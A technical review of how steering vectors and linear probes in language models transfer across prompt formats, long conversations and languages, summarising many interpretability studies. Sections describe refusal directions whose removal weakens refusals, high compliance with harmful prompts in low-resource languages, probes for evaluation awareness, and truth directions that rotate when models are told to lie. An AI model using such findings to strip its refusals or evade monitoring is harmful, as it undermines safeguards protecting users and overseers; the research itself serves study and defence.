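Even without a change of prompt, a vector's effect varied widely between inputs, and Tan and colleagues traced part of this variation to the answer tokens. They had randomised whether A or B marked the answer showing the behaviour, and did the same with "Yes" and "No", so a simple preference for one token should have cancelled out of the vector. Steering still worked better toward some tokens than others. It worked better when the answer showing the behaviour was B in a dataset about accepting changes to the model's goals, and when it was A in one about self-awareness.

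These biases explained much of the variation between inputs for some behaviours but left most of it unexplained for others. Correcting the model's general preference for a letter would not help, because the bias is in how far steering moves the answer. Averaging can also hide the bias. If the slope is 3 when B is the matching answer and −1 when A is, the average of 1 looks like a modest success.

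### Dataset or model?

The rank correlation between the two models' steerability was 0.769 with the original prompts and 0.586 with the changed prompts. Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, not the model. Squaring the correlations shows that the models share about 59% of the variation in ranks with the original prompts and 34% with the changed ones, so "mostly" fits the original prompts better. Each behaviour had only one dataset, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the behaviour from the effect of how its questions were written.

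A test that takes its source and target from the same dataset can't show which of them matters more. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) separates the two by moving vectors between datasets and between types of cue in the prompt. In Gemma-3 12B, the effect depended mainly on where the vector was applied, and vectors from other cues worked about as well as the target's own. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from any of the datasets worked on the GPQA questions, but steering was not consistently effective on the other question sets. A weak effect in a new format may therefore mean that the target is hard to steer with any vector.

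The source examples can still help predict when a vector will steer poorly. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that, across several model families, vectors tend to steer better when the positive and negative activations used to extract them are well separated.

### Function vectors and concept vectors

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, asked whether the parts of a model that drive a task also represent it the same way across formats. They studied attention heads, the parallel units within each layer's attention that each add a vector to the residual stream. Each prompt gave a few examples of a relation, such as hot → cold, followed by a new word. The prompts covered seven relations and three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple choice.

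They chose heads in two ways. Activation patching selects heads by their effect on the answer:

1. Run the model on intact prompts and record each head's average output.
2. Run it on corrupted prompts whose examples no longer show the relation, such as house → cold.
3. Replace one head's output with its average from the intact prompts, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
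4. Average this rise over prompts, relations and formats, and keep the heads with the largest effects.

Representational similarity analysis selects heads by how they group the prompts:

1. Record each head's output on all 1,050 prompts, 50 for each combination of relation and format.
2. For each head, compute the cosine between its outputs for every pair of prompts.
3. Make a second table with a 1 for each pair that shares a relation, whatever the format, and a 0 for every other pair.
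4. Compute the rank correlation between the two tables, and keep the heads with the highest values.

A function vector is the sum of the outputs of attention heads selected by activation patching, and a concept vector is the sum of the outputs of heads selected by similarity analysis. The two methods' top five heads did not overlap in any of the four models, which had 7 to 72 billion parameters.

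In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors for different relations had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 when they came from the same type of question. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, but their average cosine similarity of 0.55 within a question type indicates that they also contained some information about format.

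These heads could have a linear representation of the relation that is shared across formats and still produce the near-perpendicular function vectors that Opiełka and colleagues take as evidence against one. Suppose each vector is the sum of a format component of length 3 and a relation component of length 1, with all components perpendicular to each other. Two relations in one format then have a cosine of 9/10, and one relation in two formats has a cosine of 1/10, even though the relation adds the same vector in both formats. Subtracting one relation's vector from another's within a format would cancel the format component. These function vectors involve no such subtraction, so we can infer little from the result about a difference of means whose positive and negative examples share a format.

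The steering test used prompts with examples of two tasks, the second always translation into French. Without steering, models tended to translate. The table shows one case from Llama 3.1 70B, where the steered task was to give the opposite of "salty". The unsteered model gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. The entries are the largest gains, in percentage points.

| Format used for extraction | Function vector | Concept vector |
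| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French | Beginnings of French words, +31 and +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | Opening bracket, +53 | "sweet" +35 |

Function vectors generally steered more strongly when the source and test prompts had the same format, but they also carried over the language or layout of the source prompts. Concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects. When the examples in the prompt were in Spanish, concept vectors from English prompts steered the model towards the Spanish antonym, so they strengthened the antonym task without changing the language set by the prompt.

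But concept vectors had little effect on prompts without examples of the task. Opiełka and colleagues also used all three formats to select the heads and tune the steering strength, so the test does not show how well concept vectors would work in a format that wasn't used to select them.

### Rewording the template

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) also studied function vectors, but computed each one as the difference in mean activation of the full residual stream between prompts with correct examples of a task and prompts with incorrect ones. The experiment covered 12 tasks in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each task had eight templates, two in each of four styles: plain sentences, symbolic notation, questions and formal descriptions. Testing each template's vector on the other seven templates gave 4,032 transfers.

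The table shows the accuracy of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on six tasks. The last column is the gain over the unsteered model on other templates divided by the gain on the same template.

| Task | Unsteered | Same template | Other templates | Share of gain kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plurals | 45% | 85% | 89% | 111% |
| Antonyms | 46% | 74% | 74% | 102% |
| Country capitals | 8% | 67% | 63% | 94% |
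| Past tense | 50% | 89% | 79% | 75% |
| Synonyms | 20% | 36% | 32% | 74% |
| English to Spanish | 56% | 83% | 66% | 35% |

Steering worked on nine tasks in this model, and eight of them kept about three quarters or more of the gain. Translation into Spanish kept only about a third, which Nadaf attributes to a few templates that gave weak vectors. Transfer within a style was no better than transfer between styles in any of the six models.

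A template's accuracy with its own vector predicted how well that vector worked with other templates, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93. Some of this is probably due to differences between tasks, since an easy task scores well with any template. But wording also mattered within a task. For antonyms, the template "X has the opposite meaning of" reached 10% accuracy with its own vector, while the other seven reached 60% to 92%. Once Nadaf accounted for the task, cosine similarity explained at most another 1.1% of the variation in transfer.

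These results look more encouraging than those for multiple choice, but the two studies tested different things. All of Nadaf's templates asked the model to produce the answer itself, and subtracting within a template removes much of what the template adds. Nadaf also reports results at the best layer and steering strength, so a user who must choose both in advance should expect weaker results.

### From lettered choices to written answers

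Tan and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions, relying on earlier findings that behaviour on them generally matches behaviour in written answers. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption directly in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*. They extracted difference-of-means vectors from lettered questions about traits such as honesty, power-seeking and extraversion. On held-out questions of the same kind, adding these vectors made answers that matched the trait more common, up to a steering strength of about 2 in Llama 3 8B and 6 in Llama 3 70B.

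Hao and colleagues then applied the vectors to 540 new questions on nine behaviours. Half posed a choice in ordinary prose, and half were open-ended. They had Llama 3 70B rate each reply for the behaviour and for coherence, then multiplied the two ratings. Neither model showed a clear benefit from steering on either half. They conclude that contrastive steering is reliable only on the kind of data the vector came from.

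Steering also failed on the prose choices, so open-ended answers cannot be the whole explanation. The design also makes the negative result hard to interpret. Hao and colleagues averaged over behaviours, some of which steered much better than others on the original questions. Multiplying the ratings can hide an increase in the behaviour if coherence falls at the same time. They did not check the ratings against human judgements. They also did not extract vectors from the new questions, so those questions may have been hard to steer with any vector. The study is good evidence that success on lettered questions does not guarantee success elsewhere, but weaker evidence that contrastive vectors generally fail outside the setting they were extracted from.

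Later results are mixed. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used one set of questions to choose layers and strengths for seven behaviours in four models, then kept them fixed. The effects on those questions had a rank correlation of 0.945 with the effects on new multiple-choice questions. But the vectors transferred unevenly to open-ended tests of sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that steering changed greatly when vectors for writing traits were applied to summaries and emails. Second-person narration and the use of headers transferred poorly in both models tested, while a tweet-like style became stronger.

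### When a probe reads the format

Prompt format can make a probe misclassify prompts even when the probe seems almost perfect on its source data. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) studies probes meant to detect whether a prompt comes from a test or from ordinary use. In the usual training data, the tests are structured benchmark questions and the ordinary prompts are casual requests. Devbunova added the two missing combinations, using conversational prompts as a stand-in for informal tests and rewriting real user requests as benchmark questions. The table shows the percentage of prompts that logistic regression probes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as tests.

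| Training data | Benchmark tests | Conversational tests | Casual requests | Requests in benchmark format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark tests and casual requests | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four kinds | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The usual probe had learned the format. Prompt length did not explain this result, because Devbunova had matched prompt lengths in the training data. Rewriting casual requests in formal language without adding the benchmark structure had almost no effect.

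Training on all four kinds fixed the errors on held-out prompts from the same datasets. But Devbunova's conversational tests all came from one dialogue dataset, so the new probe may partly recognise datasets rather than a prompt's purpose. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) recommends checking how well a probe can predict the source dataset. A probe that predicts the source as accurately as the intended label may have learned only the source.

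### A format check

A check before reuse should cover every format the deployed system will use and change one feature at a time:

- **Wording:** use at least eight templates, including plain sentences, questions, symbolic notation and formal descriptions. If one wording in eight breaks the direction, eight randomly chosen templates have a 66% chance of including such a wording, and sixteen have an 88% chance.
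- **Instructions:** compare a neutral system prompt with one that encourages the behaviour and one that discourages it, then repeat with the instruction in the user's message.
- **Answer form:** test both lettered and written answers, and swap the letters. Earlier turns of dialogue need a separate test.

Every format needs examples with and without the concept. For reading, the user should calculate AUROC within each format and with all formats pooled. If AUROC is high within each format but low in the pooled data, format is shifting the scores, and a single threshold will not work. For steering, the user should calculate the slope separately for each format and answer letter.

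A direction should no longer be reused in a format if the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval is at or below 0.5 for AUROC, or at or below zero for the steering slope. It is also reasonable to stop if the direction has less than half the effect of one extracted in that format. If the direction extracted in that format fails too, extracting it again in the same way will not help.

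## Reading a direction through a long conversation

A direction can stop working partway through a conversation, even when the model and prompt format stay the same. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a factuality direction in Google's Gemma 3 27B and tested it as dialogue built up before each question (*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*). The direction came to rank wrong answers above correct ones on questions about the topic under discussion, but it still ranked answers to general science questions correctly.

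### Scoring both answers to a question

A language model wrote the yes/no questions used in the experiments, then rewrote each one to reverse the correct answer, so "Yes" and "No" are correct equally often. The researchers removed ambiguous questions by hand. Generic questions cover basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and the tested model's identity, such as whether it is a large language model. Topic questions concern the conversation itself, such as whether the model experiences qualia (subjective conscious experiences).

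Lampinen and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on generic questions to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, and used it as their direction. They added each question to the end of the conversation twice, once with each of the two answers, and recorded the residual stream at the answer token. This let them score both answers, including the one the model would not have chosen.

They summarise the scores in a margin:

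margin = Σᵢ [φ(*q*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ⁺) − φ(*q*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ⁻)]

where φ is the probe's score, *a*ᵢ⁺ is the correct answer to question *q*ᵢ and *a*ᵢ⁻ is the wrong one. The table gives an invented example.

| Question | Start: correct / wrong | Difference | Later: correct / wrong | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 / −2 | 5 | −3 / 1 | −4 |
| B | 2 / −1 | 3 | −2 / 0 | −2 |
| C | 1 / −1 | 2 | 1 / −1 | 2 |
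| **Margin** | | **10** | | **−4** |

The later margin is negative even though the probe still ranks the answers to question C correctly, so the margin can be negative without every question having flipped. Subtracting 5 from all the later scores would leave the margin at −4, so the margin can't reveal a uniform shift in scores that would stop a fixed threshold from working. A general preference for "Yes" also cancels out because "Yes" is the wrong answer to half of the questions.

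### Opposite day

The simplest test takes three turns. In the first, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer, and the model agrees. In the other two, the model answers example questions falsely. Before this exchange, a direction fitted without any earlier conversation cleanly separated correct from wrong answers to held-out science questions. The separation shrank after the announcement and reversed after the examples. A direction for ethics, fitted in the same way, also reversed.

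The model's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. The direction may therefore have tracked the answer the assistant is expected to give, which is normally the true one. To separate the two, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training set and still labelled the true answers as correct. The expected answer then matched the label in only half of the training examples, so the probe could not rely on it. They used this refitted direction in their main tests on conversations.

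### Two replayed conversations

One conversation, taken from earlier published work, is about whether the model is conscious. The other is a role play in which the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Lampinen and colleagues inserted both conversations as though Gemma had produced the replies, although it had not.

In both cases, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for topic questions became negative. The model's own answers changed similarly, as these accuracy figures show.

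| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The direction failed on the same sets of questions that the model answered badly, so it was no use as an independent check on those answers. A "generic" question can also become a topic question. Gemma answered questions about its identity much less accurately after a conversation in which it had claimed to be a god.

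Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer partly by how well the probe classified generic questions in these same conversations, so the generic margin may be somewhat less stable than it appears. The inversion appeared as soon as factuality became readable, around layers 24 to 26, and persisted in later layers, so the choice of layer does not explain it. The refit did not prevent the inversion. A direction trained without the opposite-day examples inverted in much the same way.

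The topic questions flipped again when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, changing the user's messages only where Gemma's replies required it. So the inversion doesn't depend on another model's wording either.

### Arguments, corrections and stories

In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the margin for the consciousness questions swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing.

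A single exchange could also undo part of the change. At the end of the chakras conversation, Lampinen and colleagues added a message telling the model it was being evaluated and asking it to review its replies, then a reply criticising them. The topic margin moved substantially back toward correct answers but did not become positive. Unexpectedly, the margin for generic questions fell, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

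When the user asked for a story and the model replied with science fiction, the margin changed much less than it did in the conversations. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed it, and one about a conscious language model with the same name as the model being tested changed it somewhat more. The prompt for the first story had asked for ten pages, so a long context is not enough to cause an inversion, and opposite day caused one in only three turns. The stories differed from the conversations in their questions and number of turns, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of presenting the material as fiction.

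### Other models and methods

Gemma 3 12B showed similar but weaker changes, and the 4B model showed little reliable change. The smaller model may use its context less. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day reversal, but it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly with no conversation, so the other tests had no reliable baseline. The evidence that directions invert in more natural conversations therefore comes from one model family and a few dialogues.

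Contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction without truth labels, was less robust. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 directions that classified at least 90% of held-out generic questions correctly. After the conversations, many of these directions did worse than chance even on generic questions. They did not test difference-of-means directions.

The effect of steering could also reverse. To test steering, the researchers fitted a separate direction at the token before the answer to predict whether the correct answer was "Yes" or "No". With no earlier conversation, adding this direction made "Yes" more likely. After the chakras conversation, adding it made "No" more likely on the chakra questions, while its effects on the consciousness questions were similar before and after the conversation. One successful test late in a dialogue therefore does not guarantee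 that the direction will shift answers the same way in a different dialogue.

### Changed beliefs, a role, or the wrong feature

These results have at least three possible explanations. The conversation may change what the model represents as true. The model may instead represent what its current character would say. Or the probe may have measured a feature other than factuality all along, one that matches factuality in ordinary question answering.

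The argument script is the best evidence for the role explanation, because a lasting change of belief would not reverse every time the speaker changed. Lampinen and colleagues favour this explanation, which also fits the partial recovery after the correction and the weak effect of stories. They also cite the similar results for replayed and live conversations, but this evidence is weaker, since a persuasive text could change a model's beliefs whoever wrote it.

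*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), an earlier study, gives some support to the idea that context changes what a model treats as true. Supporting or contradicting premises moved a statement's score along truth directions. Shifting the premises along a direction also partly shifted related statements, so the direction affected how the model combined the statements. But irrelevant context also moved the scores considerably, which should not happen if they measure belief.

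Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found that a role alone need not invert a truth direction. They gave Llama 3.3 70B historical personas, such as Charles Darwin, through a system prompt or up to 32 biographical question-and-answer pairs. They used logistic regression probes to score statements known today to be false. The persona would have believed some of these, such as that light waves travel through an aether, and rejected others. The personas lowered the scores of the believed claims less than those of the rejected ones, but the believed claims still scored close to the other falsehoods rather than among the truths.

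Lampinen and colleagues scored the assistant's answers, while Sturgeon and colleagues scored statements in the user's message but got much the same results when they moved the statements to the assistant's turn. Another difference is that the replayed conversations discussed the disputed claims at length, whereas the prompts and biographical facts mainly established a character. The models also differed, so the comparison cannot show which factor matters.

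The opposite-day result is good evidence that the original probe at least partly measured the wrong feature. The refit dealt with one such feature but may have left others. The stable generic margin doesn't rule this out, because a character who talks about chakras still gives the ordinary answer about sound in a vacuum. Only questions where the character's answer differs from the truth can distinguish a direction that tracks truth from one that tracks the character's answers, and on those the refitted direction followed the character.

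Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, similarly argues against reading such probes as measures of truth. He trained a logistic regression probe to predict whether a model's first answer was correct, then applied it unchanged after the user's next message. Qwen2.5-7B kept 81 wrong answers to trivia questions when asked to answer again. These covered 80 distinct questions, and the probe's score rose on 79 of them. The score also rose when a wrong answer became correct and fell when a correct answer became wrong. Tran concludes that the score tracks whether an answer persists, not whether it is true. But a score that measured truth could produce the same pattern if it shifted upward whenever the model answered a second time. The result also replicated on held-out questions only in Qwen2.5-7B, with some support from Llama-3-8B and none from four other models.

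A more decisive test would train one direction on topic questions from both early and late in some conversations, then apply it to a new conversation. If the direction ranked the answers correctly throughout, the model would have kept a stable representation of truth that the original probe did not detect. Lampinen and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Rotation across layers

A truth direction can also change between layers while the model processes a single prompt. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) computed one direction with the model instructed to answer honestly and another with it instructed to lie, each time taking the difference of means between true and false statements. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two directions were nearly parallel in the early layers, began to diverge at about layer 9, became perpendicular, and were almost opposite in later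 layers. Classifiers trained separately for each instruction could still distinguish true from false statements, so the model had not lost the information.

The same rotation occurred when an instruction told the model to agree with a user's wrong opinion, and when the model played a role that rewarded false claims, such as a salesperson on commission. The left-to-right direction also rotated when the model described a scene from another person's viewpoint. When the model gave false answers because it did not know the facts, true and false statements were less clearly separated and no comparable rotation appeared.

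The truth feature itself could stay fixed and still produce these results. As with affirmative and negated statements, each direction could be the sum of a constant truth component and a perpendicular component that changes sign, which here would represent the answer the model is about to give. Yang and colleagues kept only trials in which the model followed the instruction, so this answer component would have the opposite sign when the model lies. If it grew from 0.2 to 3 times the length of the truth component, the cosine between the honest and lying directions would fall from 0.92 to −0.8, which would look like a rotation. Averaging the two directions would cancel the answer component and leave the truth component.

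Yang and colleagues also copied the average outputs of selected attention heads from lying runs into honest ones. Copying only a few heads shifted the model's preference toward the false answer and rotated the factuality direction. Randomly chosen heads had almost no effect on either. The researchers conclude that the behaviour and the rotation probably share a cause, not that one produces the other.

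An early or middle layer may therefore be safer than a late one for monitoring a model that has been told to lie. Choosing an earlier layer would not have helped in the conversations about consciousness and chakras, because the probe's readings on the topic questions were inverted from the first layers where it worked.

### Context as rotation and scaling

Added context can turn a truth vector and change its length. If it turns the vector by an angle θ and multiplies its length by *r*, the gap between true and false statements along the original direction becomes *r* cos θ times its former size. With θ = 60° and *r* = 1.2, 60% of the gap remains. The ranking of true and false statements reverses only if θ exceeds 90°.

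Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how context changes the direction and length of truth vectors in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The contexts included fact-checks, film synopses and legal documents. For each statement, they told the model to support it in one prompt and refute it in another, then computed the vector by subtracting the activation for the false completion from the activation for the true one. The vectors with and without context were almost perpendicular in early layers, and the angle between them shrank in the middle layers. In some cases the angle grew again in later layers, especially when the context contradicted what the model had learned in training. Context usually lengthened the vectors in the middle layers, but its effect in the last layer was mixed in the models other than Llama.

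However, neither measurement depends on which completion is true, because swapping the two labels would reverse both of a statement's vectors and leave the angle and the length ratio unchanged. The results therefore show how context changes the difference between supporting and refuting a statement, but not that a general truth direction rotates.

### Testing at several depths

A direction meant for conversations needs testing at several points in a dialogue, for example before the first message and after two, five and ten turns. Each test should include both generic questions and questions about the conversation's topic. Adding each question to a separate copy of the conversation keeps one question from influencing the results of the next.

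- **Report topic and generic questions separately.** A pooled score can look acceptable because the generic questions hide an inversion on the topic.
- **Vary the content as well as the length.** The test set should include a conversation of similar length on another subject, one where the assistant changes sides, and one that ends with a correction. In Tran's experiments, models changed their answers mainly when the user supplied one, so some conversations should have the user assert a false answer.
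- **Check the threshold as well as the ranking.** As with prompt formats, pooling the scores from different depths shows whether one threshold still works.
- **Repeat any steering test at each depth.** The sign of the effect matters as much as its size.

If the topic questions fail and the user wants to check a factual claim, they can score the claim in a fresh prompt, where the direction has passed its test. This does not work for claims whose meaning depends on the conversation, and it cannot show how the model represented the claim when the model made it.

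## Using an English direction in other languages

A direction extracted from English text often steers a multilingual model in other languages too. Using the direction to detect the concept works less reliably across languages, because the same concept may shift the activations much less in another language, or in a different direction. The evidence is strongest for refusal, which researchers have tested in more than 20 languages. Each of these experiments used a single multilingual model. Moving a direction between two models trained on different languages would also require a map between the two models.

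### The refusal direction in 14 languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the refusal direction depends on the language of the prompts. They used Google Translate to translate English prompts into 13 other languages, including German, Chinese, Thai and Yoruba. For each language, they sampled 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and computed the difference of means. They first dropped harmful prompts that the model was inclined to answer, so that the positive examples would be ones it refuses. The models came from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families.

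They also measured how often three of these models, without steering, complied with 572 harmful prompts in each language. They translated the replies into English and classified them with WildGuard, a moderation model. The table shows the percentage of these prompts that each model complied with in five of the languages.

| Model | English | German | Thai | Korean | Yoruba |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
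| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 10.0 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6 | 13.5 | 21.0 | 23.4 | 74.0 |

Wang and colleagues call a language safety-aligned if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it. By this definition, Yoruba is clearly not safety-aligned in any of the three models. They apply the definition loosely, though, and count Thai as safety-aligned even though Qwen complied with 21% of the harmful Thai prompts.

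The researchers tested two hypotheses. The first is that the English direction works in other languages, perhaps because models trained mostly on English convert other languages into English-like representations partway through processing. The second, stronger hypothesis is that a direction from any safety-aligned language works in all the others. They extracted vectors from English, German and Thai prompts and added each one to the model's activations on harmful prompts in every language. If the English vector represented only English wording, it should have no effect on refusals in Thai.

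Adding the English vector reduced Gemma's compliance with harmful prompts to 0% in most languages, and from about 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Yoruba is the most informative case for Gemma because the model already refused over 90% of harmful prompts in every other language. The German and Thai vectors reduced compliance to 0% in most languages across all three models, including Llama and Qwen, which complied more often before the intervention. Removing the direction weakened refusal across languages, whichever safety-aligned language it came from.

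These results support the stronger hypothesis for the safety-aligned languages tested. However, the results for adding the direction cover only harmful requests, so they do not show whether the models also began to refuse harmless ones. Gemma did refuse harmless requests in English when Joad and colleagues added refusal directions at high strength.

### Parallel directions and weaker separation

To explain the transfer, Wang and colleagues compared each language's refusal direction with the difference-of-means vectors from the other languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine similarities were consistently high and peaked around layer 12. The English vector therefore pushes activations on a Thai prompt in roughly the same direction as the Thai refusal vector would.

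Parallel directions do not guarantee good detection, because harmful and harmless prompts may lie close together along the shared direction. Suppose English and another language have the same direction, scores along it have a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and the model refuses any prompt that scores above 1.5. Harmless prompts average 0 in both languages, while harmful prompts average 3 in English and 1 in the other language.

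| | English | Other language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Harmful prompts refused | 93% | 31% |
| Harmful prompts refused after adding 3 to every score | >99.9% | 99% |
| Harmless prompts refused after adding 3 to every score | 93% | 93% |

Steering works in the second language because it shifts the activations along the direction when the prompt fails to, whereas reading depends on the prompt to cause that shift. A steering test also needs harmless prompts because, as the last row shows, a vector strong enough to restore the missing refusals can make the model refuse nearly everything.

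Wang and colleagues measured the separation with the silhouette score. For one example, this is

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is its average distance to the other examples in its class and *b* is its average distance to those in the other class. The average over all examples is near 1 for two compact, distant groups and near 0 for overlapping ones.

| Model | English | German | Thai | Yoruba | Chinese |
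| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

English has the highest score in every model. Wang and colleagues conclude that weak separation is a key reason why harmful prompts in other languages get past a model's safety training. But the score does not closely match how often a model refuses. In Llama, Yoruba scores higher than German, although the model complied with 83% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and under 4% in German. Wang and colleagues' explanation for this mismatch is that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group but are still poorly separated from the harmless ones.

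The silhouette score is also a poor guide to how well a direction detects a concept, because it uses distances across all dimensions. If two classes differ only along one dimension, where they are 4 standard deviations apart, the AUROC along that dimension is 0.998. With 100 other dimensions of equal variance, the silhouette score is only about 0.04. A low score therefore shows that harm accounts for little of the total variation, but a direction may still detect it well. Testing this requires measuring the AUROC along the English direction in the target language.

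*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) trained logistic regression probes to detect harm in English prompts, then applied them to other languages without using any labels from those languages. The probes were worse at detecting harm in languages with fewer resources, but this loss was visible only when the harmless prompts were hard to distinguish from the harmful ones. A translated set that contrasts requests for weapons with requests for recipes could therefore make an English direction look more reliable than it is.

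### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

In the 14-language study, only Yoruba was clearly a low-resource language, one with little text and few tools for training models. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the procedure with three more: Belarusian, a Slavic language close to Russian; Bashkir, a Turkic language; and Tajik, a close relative of Persian. All the experiments used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The table shows the silhouette scores and the share of harmful prompts the model complied with before and after Ivanova added the English refusal direction.

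| Language | Before | After | Silhouette score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.05 | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.065 |

Ivanova classes English as safety-aligned, Belarusian as partially aligned, and Bashkir and Tajik as strongly misaligned. The English direction almost eliminated compliance in Belarusian but left it above 40% in Bashkir and Tajik. Ivanova interprets this to mean that the English direction has a limited ability to impose refusal in languages that are rare in the training data.

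Much of the difference comes from the starting points. The log-odds of compliance, which are less sensitive to ceiling effects, fell by about 3.4 in Belarusian, 2.4 in Bashkir and 2.7 in Tajik. By this measure, the English vector was roughly 70–80% as effective in the two misaligned languages as in Belarusian. The Belarusian figure is approximate because it depends on a rate rounded to 1%.

At layer 30, where the English refusal direction came from, it can hardly tell harmful Bashkir prompts from harmless ones, even though adding it cut compliance by more than half. Its cosine with the Bashkir refusal direction at that layer was about −0.01, so the harmful and harmless prompts used to extract the Bashkir direction have nearly the same average score along the English one. The similarity was greater at other layers, peaking around layers 35–40 for Bashkir and 20–25 for Tajik, so a test at one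 layer could miss a signal that exists elsewhere in the model.

Ivanova also used each language as a source, this time removing its direction and measuring the share of remaining refusals that disappeared. The English and Belarusian directions transferred broadly. Removing the Bashkir or Tajik direction eliminated few or none of the remaining refusals in either of those languages, and removing the Bashkir direction made refusals more common there. Ivanova concludes that directions from strongly misaligned languages do not reliably transfer anywhere.

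The Bashkir results fit this conclusion better than the Tajik ones. Judging by the compliance figures, the Bashkir direction eliminated only 1% of refusals in English and 25% in Belarusian, whereas the Tajik direction eliminated 30% and 63%. The Tajik direction therefore worked less well than the English or Belarusian direction, but it still had some effect. The tests in Bashkir and Tajik are also less sensitive, because the model refused only about a tenth of the harmful prompts in those languages to begin with.

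One likely reason the directions are weak is that a model provides few examples of refusal in a language where it rarely refuses, so the contrast may capture harm but not refusal. Sampling noise could also explain the weakness, and a split-half test could check for it.

The results come from a single model, and the translations add uncertainty. Ivanova, who does not have native fluency in the three languages, checked the machine translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, and was least confident about Bashkir. If some Bashkir prompts lost their meaning in translation, the model would separate harmful from harmless prompts less well even if its representation of harm were sound.

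### Translated and localised prompts

Even an accurate translation may describe harm in a way that local speakers would not. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English questions, then rewrote them with local references, idioms and phrasing while keeping the harmful intent.

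For each language, Oppong and colleagues took the difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts. They then computed how much of the English refusal direction **r**_en the resulting vector **r**_target contained:

retained share = (**r**_en · **r**_target) / (**r**_en · **r**_en)

Each percentage is the average harmful score minus the average harmless score in the target language, divided by the same difference in English. It depends on the angle between the vectors and on their lengths. A negative value means harmful prompts score lower than harmless ones on average. The table gives the percentages at layer 16 for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, listing literal translations first and localised prompts second.

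| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amharic | 2.1 / 1.9 | −7.4 / −7.6 | −1.2 / 0.5 |
| Hausa | −0.6 / −2.9 | −1.6 / −3.7 | 1.0 / −2.2 |
| Swahili | −7.4 / −7.7 | 27.3 / 27.7 | −1.1 / −2.3 |
| Twi | 3.7 / 2.4 | 5.8 / 4.9 | 8.6 / 6.6 |

Apart from Swahili in Llama, every value is below 10%, and half of those for literal translations are negative. Even for Swahili in Llama, the cosine with the English direction is only 0.46, and the Swahili vector is about 59% as long as the English one.

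Localising the prompts raised or lowered the retained share by at most about 3 percentage points, so nearly all of the loss was already present with literal translations. A user could find most of the loss by testing an English direction on good translations into these languages, without localising the prompts. Localisation could matter more where the direction transfers well.

The cosine similarity between the vectors for literal and localised prompts was 0.95 to 0.996. Oppong and colleagues take this as a sign that the models understand both versions but do not connect them to their safety mechanisms. This evidence is weaker than it seems because both vectors were computed by subtracting the same average for harmless prompts. If the harmful questions differed from the harmless ones in style as well as content, that difference would appear in both vectors and make them more similar.

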